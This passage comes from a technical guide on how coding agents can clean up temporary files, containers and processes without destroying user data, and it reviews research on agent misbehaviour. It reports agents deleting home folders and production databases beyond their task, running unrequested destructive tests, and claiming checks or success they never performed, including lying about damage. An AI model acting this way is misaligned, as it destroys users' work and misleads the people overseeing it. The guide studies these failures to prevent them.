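   ALTER ROLE invoices_app NOLOGIN PASSWORD NULL;
   SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
     WHERE usename = 'invoices_app';
   ```

5. The agent runs the check again. Only the new login should work.

6. The agent deletes `test-output.log`, `needle` and `old.env`. The user deletes the transcript after the session ends, unless an investigation needs it.

The check reads both passwords from files and prints only the results:

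```
python3 - "$rec/old.env" .env <<'EOF'
import sys, psycopg
from dotenv import dotenv_values
def works(path):
    try:
        url = dotenv_values(path)["DATABASE_URL"]
        psycopg.connect(url, connect_timeout=5).close()
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False
for label, path in zip(("old", "new"), sys.argv[1:]):
    print(label, "login works:", works(path))
EOF
```

The script hides error messages, so a missing file or a server that is down looks the same as a rejected password. This is why the agent runs the check twice. If the old login works in step 3 and fails in step 5, while the new one works both times, the old login almost certainly failed because of the administrator's change.

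The replacement changes the keyed hash of `.env` and the process number of the server on port 3000, both of which are in the starting-state record. The agent should note that the user made both changes, so that it doesn't later mistake them for damage.

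## Removing temporary artifacts and verifying the result

Suppose the rounding fix works by 17:20, with no accidental reset or leaked password, but the agent has left several things behind. To view a corrected invoice in the running program without touching the user's database, it started a second server on port 3001 and connected it to an empty database in a *container*, an isolated package of a program and the files it needs. It also wrote two scripts and a log file that nobody asked for.

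An agent removing temporary artifacts can mistakenly delete far more than the project it is working on. In 2025 and 2026, several agents each deleted a user's entire home folder while trying to remove something much smaller.

### Cleanup begins when the agent creates something

An agent that waits until the end to identify its temporary files has to guess from names and appearances, which are unreliable. The container software company Docker describes a man who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organize a desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

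Agents also misjudge whether anyone still needs a file. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* cites a case from April 2026 in which Codex was rewriting a Python project in Go, decided that the rewrite was complete enough for cleanup, and deleted the whole project. Auto-review, a second model that checks Codex's risky commands, had approved the deletion. Vaughan also describes a test at OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without asking, deleted virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

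To avoid guessing, the agent can delete only what its creation log lists, plus anything the user names. This works if it prepares for the deletion when it creates each item. Temporary files go into one scratch folder with a unique name, and containers and cloud resources get a label with the same name:

```
scratch=$(mktemp -d /tmp/invoice-fix.XXXXXXXX) && (cd "$scratch" && pwd -P)
docker run -d --cidfile "$rec/container" --name invoice-fix-db \
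    --label agent-task=invoice-fix.q7Rk2mXa \
    -e POSTGRES_PASSWORD=throwaway -p 127.0.0.1:5433:5432 postgres
```

The first line creates the folder and prints its real path, here `/tmp/invoice-fix.q7Rk2mXa`. The agent copies that path into the log because many harnesses run each command in a new shell, where `$scratch` would be empty.

The agent can log a container's label before creating the container, since it chooses the label. If the session crashes between the two steps, the log has an entry for a container that doesn't exist, which is harmless. If the agent created the container first, a crash could leave it running with no log entry.

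The starting-state record from 16:42 had "not checked" next to containers, so the agent first extends it. At 17:05 it lists the containers and *volumes* (Docker's separate storage areas) and finds one of each, a stopped container called `billing-test` and its volume. Both belong to the user. By the end of the task, the log looks like this:

```
16:48:30  edited   src/invoice.py     c95e0a4 -> 3f6b810
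16:49:15  created  scratch_repro.py   b41e77c             temporary
16:50:02  created  test_rounding.py   92d0fa6             requested
17:04:20  created  /tmp/invoice-fix.q7Rk2mXa              temporary
17:05:40  created  container invoice-fix-db               temporary
17:07:05  created  server.log (ignored by Git)            temporary
17:07:05  started  process 51877, python3, port 3001      temporary
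17:09:30  created  compare_totals.py in scratch folder    temporary
```

Besides the scratch folder, the agent has created six things: a test file to keep, two scripts, a log file, a container and a server. It put one script and the log in the project, where they are easier to confuse with the user's files. Before creating `server.log`, it turned on the shell's `noclobber` option, which makes `>` fail if the file already exists, so it knows that it didn't overwrite an existing file.

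It also ran the tests with `PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1` and pytest's option `-p no:cacheprovider`, so they left no cache folders to remove.

### How Codex deleted home folders

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol model reported suddenly losing data. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the investor Matt Shumer said the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his production database.

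Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when three conditions coincided:

- Codex ran in full-access mode, without a sandbox or auto-review.
- The model tried to change the variable `HOME` so that it pointed to a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

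`HOME` holds the path of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings. Pointing it to an empty folder is a normal way to test a program without touching those settings. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the faulty commands, but these two lines show how easily the mistake can happen:

```
HOME=$(mktemp -d) npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only while `npm test` is running. On the second line the variable has its usual value again, so the command deletes the user's home folder. A common safeguard is to write `"${HOME:?}"`, which stops the command if the variable is empty. It doesn't help here, because `HOME` isn't empty. If the agent had used a new name such as `scratch`, the same slip would have left that variable empty, and `rm -rf ""` deletes nothing. (Adding anything after the variable brings the danger back, since `rm -rf "$scratch"/*` becomes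 `rm -rf /*`.)

The `HOME` explanation fits the loss on Shumer's Mac but doesn't obviously fit Lemos's database, because a production database isn't normally stored in someone's home folder. Vaughan writes that the model had decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests" on the database. Correcting how the model uses `HOME` wouldn't prevent that.

In July, OpenAI's Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission modes and extra safeguards in the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Vaughan reports that Codex version 0.144.5, released on 16 July, recognises more forms of forced `rm` commands.

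Two summaries from outside OpenAI describe later fixes. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks of high-risk deletions, and more training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target of every deletion and that users can no longer enter full-access mode by accident. Neither summary includes measurements of how well the fixes work.

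The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's finding that the model is more likely to take destructive actions when instructed to be especially persistent. OpenAI's prompting guide recommends persistence, so a developer who follows it should also tell the agent not to work around a failed or uncertain deletion.

### Other routes to the same mistake

Shells make the home folder easy to delete because its short name is a single character, `~`. Willison (2025) quotes the command with which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac:

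```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

Three of the four targets are ordinary project folders. *The blast radius principle* (2026) includes the same line in a list of proposed cleanup commands, after two it calls routine. A person approving the list quickly could easily miss the line's last two characters.

Docker describes a November 2025 incident in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced `~` with the path of the home folder before `rm` started, so the command targeted the home folder instead. Writing `./~` would have deleted the right folder. The agent had created the `~` folder, so a creation log alone wouldn't have prevented the loss. The agent also has to check what the path resolves to before deleting anything.

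A safety check can work correctly and still fail to prevent a deletion. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script that would give each of his agents a separate folder in `/tmp` and delete it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the agent tested the script's safety check by giving it the path of Guillemot's home folder. The check correctly identified the path as dangerous. But the test's cleanup command used the same variable, which still held that path, so it deleted 700 GB and left `/tmp` in place.

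Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources. Tom's Hardware suggests that the harness contributed to the loss by switching to an older model partway through, but its only evidence is that model's weaker coding results. The more useful lesson is that the check and the deletion belong in the same piece of code, so that nothing can call one without the other. Tests of that code should use only made-up folders.

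### The junctions and the 48,218 files

A path that looks correct can also point to a different location. In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *I broke something* gives the fullest account.

The developer used the software to analyse historical stock-options data. He had told the agent to copy the relevant files, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a set of files for testing. The old mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere, in this case to the developer's live files.

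When the cleanup step deleted the old mirror, it followed the junctions and also deleted files in the folders they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, but only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the script had a guard for the junctions themselves, but the guard didn't cover the folders below them.

The deletion also removed stored Git objects. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore their contents. Counting the tracked files would not have revealed the damage.

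The account comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so nobody can check the exact numbers, but the mechanism is well known. Commenters blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server. A remote copy would have saved his committed files but not his uncommitted work.

Renaming the old mirror would have been safer than deleting it. A rename on the same disk changes one entry in the parent folder and doesn't open any of the folders inside, so the junctions would have moved with the mirror and the live files would have stayed where they were. The agent could then have checked the live files before deleting anything. On Windows, `rmdir` without the `/s` option removes only the junction.

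On Linux and macOS, `rm -rf` removes the symbolic links it finds inside a folder and leaves their targets alone. But it does delete files inside a *mount*, which is a disk or folder that the system makes available inside another folder. This is easy to forget when working in a container. If the agent starts one with the user's project mounted at `/work`, running `rm -rf /work/*` inside the container deletes the user's files.

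### Deleting from the list

This script puts the checks and the deletion together. The first argument is the scratch folder's path, copied from the creation log, and the second is the folder to delete:

```
python3 - /tmp/invoice-fix.q7Rk2mXa "$target" <<'EOF'
import os, shutil, sys
root, target = sys.argv[1:]
if not target:
    sys.exit("the path is empty")
real = os.path.realpath(target)
if os.path.commonpath([root, real]) != root:
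    sys.exit("outside the scratch folder: " + real)
for folder, dirs, files in os.walk(real):
    for name in dirs + files:
        item = os.path.join(folder, name)
        if os.path.realpath(item) != item or os.path.ismount(item):
            sys.exit("leads elsewhere: " + item)
shutil.rmtree(real)
EOF
```

1. It refuses an empty path. This has to come first, because Python resolves an empty path to the current folder, which could be the user's project.
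2. It resolves the path and refuses anything outside the scratch folder. This would have stopped all the home-folder deletions above, since the home folder isn't inside `/tmp/invoice-fix.q7Rk2mXa`.
3. It goes through the contents and stops at the first link, junction or mount. `realpath` resolves Windows junctions too, whereas Python's more obvious test, `islink`, doesn't recognise them.

The third check will sometimes stop the script at a harmless link. For example, a Python virtual environment usually contains links to the system's copy of Python. The agent then removes only the link and runs the script again. The script can still miss a folder mounted from elsewhere on the same disk, so an agent that has used mounts should also check the system's list of mounts, which `findmnt` prints on Linux.

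`scratch_repro.py` and `server.log` are in the project, so the script refuses to delete them. The agent removes them by exact name and without `-r`, which means the command can't delete a folder. It first checks that the script is still the version it wrote:

```
[ "$(git hash-object scratch_repro.py | cut -c1-7)" = b41e77c ] &&
    rm -- scratch_repro.py
```

If the hash has changed, the agent should leave the file and ask.

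The agent has to stop its server before deleting `server.log`, because a running program can recreate its log. The user's server also runs `python3`, so `pkill python3` would stop both. The agent instead compares the name and start time of process 51877 with the log and then runs `kill 51877`. Looking up the process by port can also go wrong, because `lsof -ti :3001` includes programs connected to the port, such as the user's browser, unless the agent adds `-sTCP:LISTEN`.

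For the container, the command is `docker rm -f -v "$(cat "$rec/container")"`. The `-v` option matters because the standard PostgreSQL image creates an unnamed volume, and Docker keeps it otherwise. `docker container prune` would be shorter, but it deletes every stopped container, including the user's `billing-test`. The label is for finding anything the log missed:

```
docker ps -aq --filter label=agent-task=invoice-fix.q7Rk2mXa
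```

### Comparing two sets

After the deletions, the agent repeats the commands from the starting-state record with the same options and compares the results. Let *S* be the set of items that existed at the start and *E* the set that exists now. The cleanup is correct if three statements are true:

- The items in *E* but not in *S* are the requested results, plus anything the user has added in the meantime.
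- The items in *S* but not in *E* are ones that the user asked the agent to delete or deleted personally.
- The items in both sets have the same content as before, except for the requested edits and the user's own changes.

The creation log is what separates the agent's changes from the user's:

| At the start | In the creation log | Now | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | No | Present, same content | Nothing |
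| Present | No | Present, different content | Leaves it and mentions it |
| Present | No | Missing | Looks for a command that could have deleted it, then tells the user |
| Present | Edited | Present | Checks that only the requested lines differ |
| Absent | Temporary | Present | Deletes it |
| Absent | Requested | Missing | Restores it, because the cleanup went too far |
| Absent | No | Present | Leaves it and mentions it |

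The last row covers both a new file from the user and a by-product the agent forgot to log, because the agent may not be able to tell them apart.

Files are only part of the comparison. Other resources have their own commands and their own typical leftovers:

| Item | How to compare | What cleanup often leaves or damages |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and ports | `lsof` and `ps`, as at the start | A child process that keeps running after its parent has stopped |
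| Containers | `docker ps -a --no-trunc` | Stopped containers, which plain `docker ps` doesn't list |
| Volumes | `docker volume ls -q` | Unnamed volumes |
| Worktrees | `git worktree list --porcelain -z` | An entry for a folder that the agent deleted with `rm` instead of `git worktree remove` |
| Branches, tags and stashes | `git for-each-ref` and `git stash list` | A temporary branch, or an old branch at a new commit |
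| Packages | `pip freeze` | Dependencies of a package the agent has uninstalled, and older packages that the installation upgraded |
| Settings | Keyed hashes of the settings files | A changed default that affects other projects |
| Cloud resources | A search for the task's label | Disks and addresses that remain after their server has gone |

Changes in ignored folders such as `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep their packages, may not appear in `git status` (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). The easiest solution is not to install anything there. An agent that needs an extra Python package can install it in a virtual environment inside the scratch folder, so that deleting the folder also removes the package.

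`git worktree remove` refuses to delete a worktree with uncommitted changes, and `git branch -d` refuses to delete a branch with unmerged commits. If either command refuses, the agent should find out whose work is there before forcing the deletion.

### What a successful command proves

An exit code of 0 means that a command finished without reporting an error. This is weaker evidence than it sounds:

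- `rm -f scrach_repro.py` returns 0 even though the misspelled file doesn't exist and the real one is still there.
- `kill` returns 0 once it has sent the signal, and the process may take several seconds to stop or ignore the signal altogether.
- `docker rm` returns 0 and can leave a volume behind.
- A cloud service may report success when it has only started the deletion.
- `rm -rf "$HOME"` returns 0 if it manages to delete everything.

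Agents often discard even this evidence by adding `2>/dev/null`, which hides error messages, or `|| true`, which turns a failure into a success. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from 4 August in which a Windows user asked Codex to inspect old session files. The agent put a session file's path where the shell expects a program, so the shell ran the file as a script. The file contained OpenAI's safety instructions for the model, which included `rm -rf $HOME` in backticks as an example of a forbidden command. Shells execute text in backticks, so the shell deleted the user's home folder. The agent's command hid the error messages and ignored the exit status, and execution continued without a warning.

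The absence of an error or a deletion command doesn't prove that no files were lost either. Vaughan also cites a Codex user who lost 417 session transcripts while the desktop app was running. The app logged no error, and nobody noticed for about four hours. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, an unverified forum report from September 2026, describes a user's Documents folder that was empty although the session log showed no command to delete it. A command log records what the agent asked for, which can differ from what happened on the disk.

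An agent's statement that it has cleaned up is even weaker evidence, because the model can write it without running any check. According to Vaughan's account of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed that a calculation "had been computed and verified" when it hadn't. Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted to damage in 152 reports, and in 11% of those the agent lied about what had happened. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

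Some agents report their mistakes honestly. The one that deleted the 48,218 files told its user to stop and read, and said it had broken something. But a user can't tell an honest report from a false one by reading it, so the agent should base its final message on the output of the comparison. For a risky task, the harness or the user should run the comparison instead of the agent.

### Checking the invoicing project

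Before the cleanup, `git status` lists seven entries: the user's original five, `test_rounding.py` and `scratch_repro.py`. It doesn't show `server.log`, because Git ignores it. Afterwards there should be six:

```
 M README.md
 M src/invoice.py
MM src/tax.py
?? draft_migration.sql
?? notes.md
?? test_rounding.py
```

An empty list would mean that user work was missing, but the number six isn't enough by itself either. If the agent had deleted `notes.md` and forgotten `scratch_repro.py`, there would still be six entries. It has to compare the names, which it can do with the saved output of the full status command from the start and a new copy from the end:

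```
for f in start end; do
  tr '\0' '\n' < "$rec/status-$f" | sort > "$rec/$f.txt"
done
comm -3 "$rec/start.txt" "$rec/end.txt"
```

`comm -3` prints only the lines that differ. Here it should print one line, `? test_rounding.py`. Because the status command included ignored files, branches and stashes, this result also shows that `server.log` is gone, `.env` still exists, the agent made no commit and the number of stashes is unchanged. It also shows that the staged version of `src/tax.py` is unchanged.

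The comparison doesn't cover edits on disk, so the agent hashes the files it wasn't supposed to change:

```
git hash-object README.md src/tax.py draft_migration.sql notes.md
```

The results should begin with 7d20b1c, e2b7790, 5c3d8ef and a06f412, as in the record. The agent recomputes the keyed hash of `.env` with the key from the record folder and expects 3be91d07. `git stash list` should still give 90d4c6b.

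`src/invoice.py` needs a check of its own. It should differ from its starting content only by the agent's fix, but the user also edited it at 16:53. So the agent takes its fix out of a copy and compares what remains with the version from 16:42:

```
git merge-file -p src/invoice.py "$rec/agent.py" "$rec/start.py" > "$rec/undone.py"
diff "$rec/start.py" "$rec/undone.py"
```

If nobody else had touched the file, `diff` would print nothing. In the example it prints one changed line:

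```
6c6
<     return f"{amount:.2f}"
---
>     return f"{amount:.2f} EUR"
```

This difference is the user's edit from 16:53. A second difference would mean the agent changed something beyond the fix or the user made another edit, and the agent would have to find out which.

Outside Git, port 3001 should be free, and port 3000 should still belong to process 48213, started at 13:05:22. Docker should list only `billing-test` and its volume, as it did at 17:05, and `ls` should no longer show the scratch folder. The agent then runs the tests again, because the new test will fail if it needs a file that the cleanup removed.

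### The final report

The user needs to know what the agent changed, what it left alone, what it removed and how it checked. They also need to know what it didn't check, because otherwise they may assume that it checked everything. For the example, the message could be:

```
Changed      src/invoice.py: line totals now round half a cent up
Added        test_rounding.py. All tests pass. I committed nothing.
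Left alone   your edits to README.md, src/tax.py and src/invoice.py,
             including "EUR", which appeared while I was working;
             notes.md, draft_migration.sql, .env, your stash,
             the container billing-test and your server on port 3000
Removed      scratch_repro.py, compare_totals.py and their scratch folder,
             server.log, the container invoice-fix-db with its volume,
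             and my server on port 3001
Checked      files, staged changes, stash and port 3000 against 16:42;
             containers and volumes against 17:05. The only new item
             is the test. Without my fix, src/invoice.py matches your
             16:42 version except for "EUR".
Not checked  installed packages, settings outside the project,
             and text in your editor that you haven't saved
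Kept         the record folder, with a snapshot of your files from 16:42.
             Tell me when you've looked at the result and I'll delete it.
```

The two times under "Checked" matter because the agent recorded the list of containers 23 minutes after everything else. According to its log, it started no containers before 17:05, but it can't prove that the list was the same at 16:42. If a check had failed, that result would belong at the top of the message.

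## How well instructions, training and restricted tools prevent these failures

These precautions work only if the agent takes them. A user can ask for them in written instructions, a developer can train the model to take them, and a harness can exclude the commands that cause the damage. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but on different models and with different measures.

### What SWE-MISBEHAVIOR counts

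The broadest test, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026), contains 7,427 tasks based on 115 real Python repositories. In the code generation tasks, the agent fills in a missing function. In the file management tasks, it deletes a file or moves a function to another file. In the system tasks, it runs or tests a function.

Each run can fail on 11 measures:

- Four concern code: invalid syntax, changes to the surrounding code, a changed function signature (its name and inputs), and changes to text inside the function that the agent should have kept.
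- Four concern files: creating, changing or deleting files without a request, and reading the wrong set of files.
- Two concern the machine: unnecessary changes to the environment and excessive use of resources.
- The last is failing to do the task.

The test software finds unrequested file changes by comparing the repository before and after the run, much as an agent should when it verifies its own cleanup. It ignores caches and any temporary files that the agent removed before finishing. For four measures, including environment changes, a language model reads the session log and decides whether there was a violation.

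Ten combinations of agent and model were each tested on 1,000 of the tasks. Three open-source agents, OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, each ran with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models are from 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

| Unrequested result | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Combination with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
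| New files left behind, system tasks | 2.5% | 79% | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Environment changes, system tasks | 0.5% | 53% | OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Existing files changed, system tasks | 0% | 30% | OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Files deleted, file management tasks | 3.5% | 24% | smolagents with GPT-5 |

A low rate of leftover files isn't always a good sign. Agno with GPT-5 left files behind in only 2.5% of the system tasks, but it failed 98% of them.

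The 79% may overstate the problem, because half of the system tasks ask the agent to test a function, and a user who asks for a test may want to keep the test file. The tasks that only ask the agent to run a function are a better measure. OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder left files behind in 82% of those tasks, while smolagents with the same model did so in 2%, so the agent software can make a large difference even when the model is the same.

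Almost all of the 24% comes from the tasks that ask the agent to delete any file with imports it can't resolve. The researchers had moved one such file into each package from another repository. GPT-5 in smolagents deleted at least one other file in 92% of these runs. Across the nine combinations with detailed results, the rate ranged from 10% to 92%, but none of them deleted anything else when the request gave the file's path. Each rate comes from only 50 runs, but the difference supports deleting files by exact name from a creation log.

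In one published case, Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted one of a project's source files during cleanup. It had been asked to run a function that summarises text. It replaced the file with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file as if it were temporary, and reported success. If the agent had recorded the project's starting state, it could have seen that the file was there before it started.

### The judge behind the 53%

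The figure for environment changes is much less reliable than the file counts. Three people labeled 200 runs, and their majority answer on environment changes matched that of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, in 92.5% of them. But violations were rare in this sample, so a judge that always answered "no violation" would also have agreed with people most of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

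κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The judge's kappa was −0.01.

The researchers attribute this to the rarity of violations and to very long logs, but the problem may be bigger. If both figures describe the same 200 runs, either the Gemini judge or the people must have flagged 14 runs, and the other must have flagged only one, which was not among the 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers also tried as a judge, agreed with the people in 98% of the runs, so the people can't have flagged 14. They must have found one violation, which Gemini missed, and Gemini must have flagged 14 runs that they considered harmless.

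The 53% may therefore be far too high, though some of the violations are real. In one published log, the agent's task was to complete a single function, but it also installed packages, edited a test file and ran `git add`, `git commit` and `git revert`.

### Written rules, narrower tools and a selection of both

The researchers then tried to reduce these failures in smolagents and OpenHands, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first added 12 rules to the prompt, including changing only what the task requires, creating and deleting files only when necessary, and removing temporary files before finishing.

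Next, they left out the rules and gave the agents five specialised tools. Two find the files that a function depends on or that refer to it. The other three copy, replace or remove one function without changing the rest of the file. In `src/invoice.py`, replacing only `line_total` would have protected the user's "EUR", which is in another function. But if the model had written the new version from an old copy, this wouldn't have protected the discount, which is inside `line_total`.

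Their full method, CODE-KIT, combines the two. A second model reads the request and picks only the rules and tools that the task needs. The table shows failure rates in percent, with smolagents first and OpenHands second:

| Method | Files left behind | Files deleted | Environment changes | Average of all 11 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 6.67 / 6.44 | 3.33 / 7.00 | 6.50 / 26.17 | 12.77 / 18.19 |
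| Written rules | 7.56 / 7.17 | 5.00 / 4.50 | 8.33 / 17.61 | 13.02 / 17.04 |
| Narrower tools | 2.33 / 8.06 | 3.17 / 5.67 | 2.00 / 18.39 | 10.54 / 15.79 |
| CODE-KIT | 0.33 / 2.17 | 2.50 / 4.39 | 7.39 / 16.39 | 6.11 / 12.31 |

The rules barely changed the average. Both agents left slightly more files behind, even though one rule told them to remove temporary files. The researchers conclude that an agent can't make careful edits with coarse tools, however well it knows the rules. That is plausible for edits but explains the leftover files less well, since the agents could already delete files. The rules coincided with fewer deletions in OpenHands, and the increase in smolagents was only from 16 to 25 runs out of 200 file management tasks.

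Offering every tool at once caused a different problem. In one run, the agent only had to delete a file, but it tried to use the tool for replacing a function to write a small program to delete it, and kept trying until it ran out of steps. In smolagents, the share of runs that failed the task rose from 32% to 53%. CODE-KIT reduced it to 24%, which suggests that choosing the right tools matters as much as having them.

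The averages make CODE-KIT look more useful for protecting files than it is, because they give a deleted file the same weight as a syntax error. In smolagents, 43% of the total improvement came from reading the right files, and only about 1% came from fewer deletions. An agent also fails the reading measure if it opens a single file that isn't on the researchers' list. With Qwen3-Coder, CODE-KIT cut the average by 12% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, but excessive use of resources rose sharply in both.

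OpenHands improved less partly because its ordinary editor and shell remained available, so the agent could bypass the new tools. Progent, another system in the comparison, prevents this by checking each tool call against a policy. The researchers wrote the policies by hand for each kind of task. For example, an agent that only had to run a function couldn't change or delete any file. The researchers don't compare Progent's file results with the others because the policy rules out many of the failures in advance. That protects users, but someone has to know before the task starts which files the agent will need, and a policy for whole files can't protect the user's lines in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

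### A sentence that stopped the rewrites

Written instructions worked much better in another experiment. Many projects have an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads before it starts. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what happens when that file is out of date. They cite a count across 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of these files had never changed after their first commit.

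Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` where the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in all. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to list the conflicts in the final reply.

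| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 89.4% | 100% |

The rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from the project's existing files. The project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20 runs. One agent replaced a class that the tests depended on, because `AGENTS.md` specified plain text constants instead. In the example repository, such a rewrite could overwrite the afternoon's uncommitted work.

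Claude Code never rewrote existing code. It identified the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence and mentioned it to the user, but still followed the outdated file in most of its choices.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that the harness passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as command output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over command output so that text planted in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. The added sentence is also an instruction, so it can override the outdated line. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test others.

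The instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. A team halfway through replacing `print` with logging would have a correct file and outdated code, so the same sentence would make the agent write more `print` commands. A team in that position shouldn't use that sentence.

### When a sentence is enough

Xu and Wu's agents had read both the file and the code, and their tools could write either version. They lacked only a decision about which source to follow, which a one-sentence instruction could supply.

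An instruction can't supply facts that the agent doesn't have. "Delete only the files you created" is clear, but an agent without a creation log can't reliably follow it. A rule against destructive commands also fails if the agent misjudges what a command will do, as the PocketOS agent did.

Even with the sentence, 8.6% of choices didn't follow the existing code. That rate is acceptable for the style of a log message but not for deleting a production database, where a mistake does much more harm and the user needs a backup and a restriction that the agent can't ignore.

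Instructions may also lead agents to leave fewer files behind. Claude Code's built-in prompt includes the rule "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code with Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler agent without this rule, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Claude Code wrote an average of 0.43 near-copies of earlier scripts per task, and Mini-SWE-Agent wrote 2.54. Most of Claude Code's copies were passed straight to Python, which leaves no file to clean up. Hu and colleagues link this to the rule, but they didn't test Claude Code without it. Claude Code also has better editing tools, which could explain some of the difference.

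The researchers also wrote general advice for the agents' prompts, and it cut the cost of a task by 8% to 42%. Advice that the agents wrote from their own session logs saved at most 22%, because it tended to describe details of particular sessions. Users who let an agent write its own instruction file may run into the same problem.

These results don't show that one sentence generally works better than 12 rules, because Xu and Wu used 2026 models, while the test of the 12 rules used a 2025 model. The newer models may follow instructions better.

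### Rewarding a model for leaving user edits alone

OpenAI has tried to change the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward:

1. The model starts a coding task.
2. A simulated user makes edits that conflict with the model's work.
3. The model earns a reward if it doesn't revert those edits during the task.

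OpenAI also created a test of how often a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give later scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Score | Where OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, November 2025 |
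| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | GPT-5.2 addendum, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | GPT-5.5 card |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 | GPT-5.5 card, then GPT-5.6 card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | GPT-5.6 card, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | GPT-5.6 card |
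| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | GPT-5.6 card |

The scores rose for most of this period, but the whole rise can't be attributed to training. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added text to the Codex CLI prompt telling the model to ask the user about conflicting edits. The system cards don't report tests of the training and the added text separately.

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to work more independently and to avoid overwriting user changes without extra prompts telling them to be cautious. Sol, a GPT-5.6 model, failed 17% of these deliberately difficult tests (a score of 0.83), compared with 12% for GPT-5.5 (0.88). Removing the prompts may explain some of the increase. Each model completed the task without overwriting anything in only 44% of cases.

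A model can earn this reward by never reverting anything, even if it can't tell its own changes from the user's. OpenAI later tested whether models can tell the difference by having them undo their own work after a long session while leaving the user's in place. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the first test, preserved the user's work in only 8% of these cases. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.5 on such tasks, and it preserved the user's work in 57%. It also undid its own changes perfectly in 52%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

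This is a large improvement, but 57% is far too low to rely on, so the agent still needs its saved copies of the files. These figures all come from OpenAI, which has released newer models since.

### Low rates over a million sessions

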